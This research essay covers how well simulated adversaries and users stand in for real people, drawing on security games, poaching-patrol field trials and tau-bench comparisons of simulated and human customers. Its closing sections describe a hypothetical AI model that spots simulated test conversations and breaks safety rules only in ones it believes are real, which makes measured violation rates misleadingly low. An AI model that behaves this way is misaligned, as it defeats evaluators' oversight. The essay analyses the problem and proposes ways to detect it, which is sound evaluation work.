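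Suppose one guard divides the time equally between two gates. A successful attack earns 8 points at gate A and 6 at gate B, and an attacker caught at either gate loses 2. The expected values are 3 and 2, so a perfectly rational attacker always chooses A. For an attacker with a given λ, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^−λ), which is 63% when λ = 0.55 and over 99% when λ = 5.

### Laboratory tests with human attackers

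The value 0.55 comes from Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues' *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), which extends experiments they published in 2011. They built an online game with three guards and eight gates, modelled on the airport's eight terminals. Players saw the rewards, penalties and guard probabilities, and earned or lost a cent per point. In the main experiment, at least 80 people played each of 70 games, one for each combination of seven sets of payoffs and ten defences.

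Only about a third of the choices went to the gate with the highest expected value. The rational model and quantal response both predict that gate as the most likely choice, so their top predictions were wrong equally often. Quantal response better predicted how the other choices would spread. The distance between the predicted and actual shares for the eight gates was 0.22 for quantal response and 0.76 for the rational model.

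In six of the seven sets of payoffs, a defender who planned for this spread did significantly better than one who planned for a rational attacker. The plan for a rational attacker can leave unattractive targets unguarded. It never guarded one gate where the attacker's reward was only 1 and the penalty was 10. Two other plans left that gate almost unguarded, and about 10% of players attacked it. The defender lost 6 points each time they succeeded.

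A model of the attacker is worth building only if a defence based on it beats one that needs no model. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents a defence of the second kind. It is designed for an attacker who makes the best choice, but if the attacker chooses something else, the defender's extra loss can't exceed what the attacker gives up. In 8,823 games with 363 people, it did at least as well as a defence based on a quantal-response model of the attacker in over 90% of 104 sets of payoffs.

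Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the problem was the use of expected value. They replaced U with a simple weighted sum, which they fitted to the choices of 33 people in ten games:

−9.85x + 0.37R + 0.15P.

With these weights, raising guard coverage by ten percentage points deters people from choosing a target about as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points. In a test on 100 other sets of payoffs, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51% of cases and detectably wrong in the rest. Ordinary quantal response was compatible in 8% of cases.

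The defence built on the new model clearly beat the robust one in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and clearly lost in one. But when Nguyen and colleagues gave the robust defence the same weighted sum and tuned its main setting, the new model's defence clearly won in only five sets and clearly lost in three. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing what attackers care about, which helps either kind of defence.

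They also tested the model on 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. The model fitted to online workers still produced a better defence than the assumption of perfect rationality in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Its lead over the original robust defence shrank to six clear wins and three clear losses. Because the experts were standing in for real attackers, the test shows that the model carries over to skilled players of the game but doesn't show that it carries over to terrorists.

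In all these experiments, the players had no reason to change their approach from one game to the next. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones*, asked people to play a poacher in five rounds spread over weeks, with new ranger patrols each time. Players changed their choices according to whether their earlier attacks had succeeded. A model fitted to the first round wrongly gave guard coverage a positive weight, as if poachers were attracted to rangers, although players were avoiding the most heavily guarded areas. Kar and colleagues respond to this error by dropping the model's assumption that people take probabilities at face value, since people typically perceive them in a distorted way. They treat the narrow range of situations that players met in the early rounds as a separate problem, which more data of the same kind would not have solved. The poker records of Orange playing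 against itself also covered too narrow a range of situations.

### Field tests of poaching models

Real poachers are harder to study because rangers don't find all of their snares. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) uses rangers' records to predict where poachers will strike and to plan patrols. A snare in these records proves poaching, but an empty search proves little because snares are well hidden. PAWS therefore trains several models, each on data that leaves out empty searches below a different level of patrol effort.

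*AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes two early tests in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, the first in two areas and the second in 27 areas over eight months. The first had no control group, and in the second only 9% of the areas were in the high-risk category. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, ran larger tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, so that the model could not succeed by repeating known hotspots, and did not tell the rangers which areas it considered dangerous. The table gives the number of one-kilometre squares where rangers found signs of poaching, out of those they patrolled:

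| Trial | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The model ranked the risk groups correctly in every trial, and the differences are statistically significant for the two Ugandan trials combined and for each Cambodian trial. But the Ugandan rangers also searched harder where the predicted risk was high. In the first trial they covered about 4 kilometres per high-risk square and 1.3 per low-risk square. Per kilometre, they found signs of poaching in more low-risk squares (2 in 12.6 kilometres) than high-risk ones (6 in 71.6). This rate is biased against the model, because further searching in a square already counted as a find adds distance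 but can't add another find. In the first Cambodian trial, rangers put similar effort into all three groups, so it is the strongest evidence that the model had learned something about real poachers.

Rangers at Srepok removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month of the tests, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. This comparison is weaker because it has no control group, and the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Xu and colleagues also report that accounting for uncertainty when planning patrols increases snare detection by 30% on average, but they calculated that figure from the model's own predictions.

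The field tests support limited behavioural fidelity, in that the model can rank places by risk while poachers behave much as before. They did not test where poachers would go if rangers permanently moved their patrols to the high-risk squares, which a park manager who wants to use the model needs to know.

### Why a less accurate model can give a better defence

PAWS predicts attacks first and plans patrols afterwards. It seems natural to make the predictions as accurate as possible, but *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) had already pointed out that accuracy is not enough to find the best defence. An invented example shows why. A ranger team can fully protect one of three sites, and poachers will attack one site regardless of where the team goes:

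| Site | Loss if attacked | True chance of attack | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| B | 10 | 45% | 48% | 70% |
| C | 10 | 45% | 48% | 20% |

Model 1 is much closer to the truth overall. Model 2 is 13% worse by cross-entropy, a standard measure of prediction error. But Model 1 puts the expected loss at 4 for site A and 4.8 for each of the others, so the team goes to B or C and prevents an expected loss of 4.5. Model 2 puts the expected loss at 10 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so the team goes to A and prevents an expected loss of 10. Model 2's large errors don't lead the team to the wrong site because they concern B and C, which matter little.

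Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) used this effect in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*. They trained a model to maximise an estimate of the defender's score instead of the accuracy of its predictions. On data from Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, its cross-entropy was 2 to 20% worse than a conventionally trained model's, but it led to better defences. The advantage was statistically significant in games with 24 targets and borderline in games with eight. In simulations, where they could examine the errors more closely, the new model was more accurate about important targets and less accurate about the rest.

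The study calculated the defender's score from a formula fitted to earlier players' choices and did not test the new defences on people. The result therefore assumes that this formula describes how people would react to a different defence. In the study's simulations, the conventional model also caught up once it had enough data, because it then made so few errors that it mattered little where they fell.

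A stand-in's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is good enough for an evaluation. Errors matter in proportion to their effect on the score, as in the version of the fidelity bound that allows for harmless mistakes. But a model that suits one decision may fail at another. If the valuable animals leave site A, reducing the loss there to 10, and the loss at C rises to 20, relying on Model 2 would send the team to B and prevent an expected loss of 4.5. Relying on Model 1 would now send it to C and prevent 9.

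### Simulated customers and real ones

The largest recent comparisons are of emulated customers with real ones. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service for an airline or a shop, and a language model usually plays the customer. The agent has to follow company policy and use tools to change bookings or orders. A program then checks whether the final database is correct.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators in the role of the customer, using the same 165 tasks and the same agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

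The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give names, order numbers and other details at once, whereas people often gave them in pieces. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulated customers were also less likely to accuse the agent and more polite; 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite language, compared with 15% of people's. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, saw a similar pattern in planning tasks such as organising a trip. Simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while the 146 human participants tended to work step by step. That comparison is looser because the two groups had different tasks and partly different assistants.

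As with the poaching models, a simulator could behave very differently from people and still produce similar results. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its rate with people. Among the 16 simulators in their main comparison, GPT-4o had the smallest average difference, at 9.6 percentage points, while different groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. Yet GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity of communication style, compared with 87.4 for people.

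The agent succeeded less often with four simulators specially trained to imitate users or people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions. An evaluator who looked only at success rates might have concluded that the simulators were behaving like demanding customers.

The benchmark's definition of success is also questionable, a problem that even a perfect simulated customer would not fix. People judged 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures to be successful, and they judged a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

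In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulator and the choice of people affect an agent's measured success. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shopping tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. Average success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a leaderboard, that gap of about 9 percentage points could easily be mistaken for a real difference between two agents.

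They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks where the agent failed all five simulated runs to tasks where it succeeded in all five. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

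Part of the first difference is probably a selection effect. If a task has a true success rate of 20%, the agent will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and it will then seem to do better with whoever tries next. A selection effect can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

The agent also succeeded more often with American speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate is based on only 22 people. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

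The design of the task sample fixed the average simulated success rate at 50%, almost the same as the actual rate for speakers of Standard American English. But at individual levels of difficulty, the simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points for that group. These errors happened to cancel out, which shows that a simulator can match the average for real people and still be inaccurate at each level of difficulty.

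### What carries over to opponents

These users wanted the agent to succeed and had no reason to study its weaknesses. They were also paid to act out a written task, so even the human figures may differ from those for customers with their own money at stake.

Evaluators can apply the same method directly to simulated criminals by keeping the tested system and tasks fixed, replacing the simulated criminals with real people and measuring how the results change. The results will probably depend on the simulating model here too, since there is no obvious reason to expect models that simulate customers differently to simulate criminals alike. The lesson about groups probably applies as well, because fraudsters also vary in language, patience and skill.

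The size and direction of the error in the customer studies do not carry over to simulated attackers. A language model that plays a fraudster may give up too politely and reveal too much, which would make a defence look better than it is. But an attacker trained to win, with hundreds of attempts, may be far more dangerous than any ordinary fraudster. The customer studies do not show which effect is larger in a given test. They also leave out adaptation, which was already visible in the five-round poaching game and would matter much more with an opponent who gains from the system's failures.

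### When the tested model recognises a stand-in

A scripted network defence responds only to its attacker's actions, whether the attacker is real or artificial. A language model may also detect that its counterpart is artificial, infer that it is being tested and behave differently as a result.

The customer studies suggest that simulated customers would be easy to notice. If messages were independent, a person who writes short messages 29% of the time would have about a 3% chance of writing none in a conversation of ten messages. GPT-4o, which writes them 1% of the time, would have about a 90% chance. If a person and GPT-4o were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a customer who wrote no short messages was GPT-4o would be about 97%. UserLM-8b, one of the specially trained models, was even more obvious because it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent when it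 was supposed to be the customer.

In a hypothetical example, a model breaks a safety rule in 10% of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. It recognises 90% of simulated conversations as tests and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests. The evaluators would measure a violation rate of 1%, but the rate in real conversations would be 9.5%. Running more simulated conversations would make the evaluators more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

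A more realistic counterpart would reduce this error. The total variation distance that limits the error in a score also limits how well anyone can tell simulated conversations from real ones. If half the conversations are real and the distance is 0.1, even a perfect judge could classify only 55% of them correctly. But this limit covers only differences in the counterpart's behaviour, so an implausible company database or an oddly convenient opportunity to misbehave could still reveal the test.

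It is also hard to make a model imitate people more realistically by changing its instructions. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more human-like persona for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviour became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the agent's success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. They regard this as a small first experiment that does not rule out better instructions working.

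Evaluators could check whether a model recognises simulators by giving people and simulators the same tasks, then asking the model to guess which it was dealing with. If it guesses well and breaks rules mostly with the people, recognition is a likely cause, although differences in how the people behaved could also explain the result. Poor guesses would be weaker evidence against recognition, because a model may recognise a test without reporting it.
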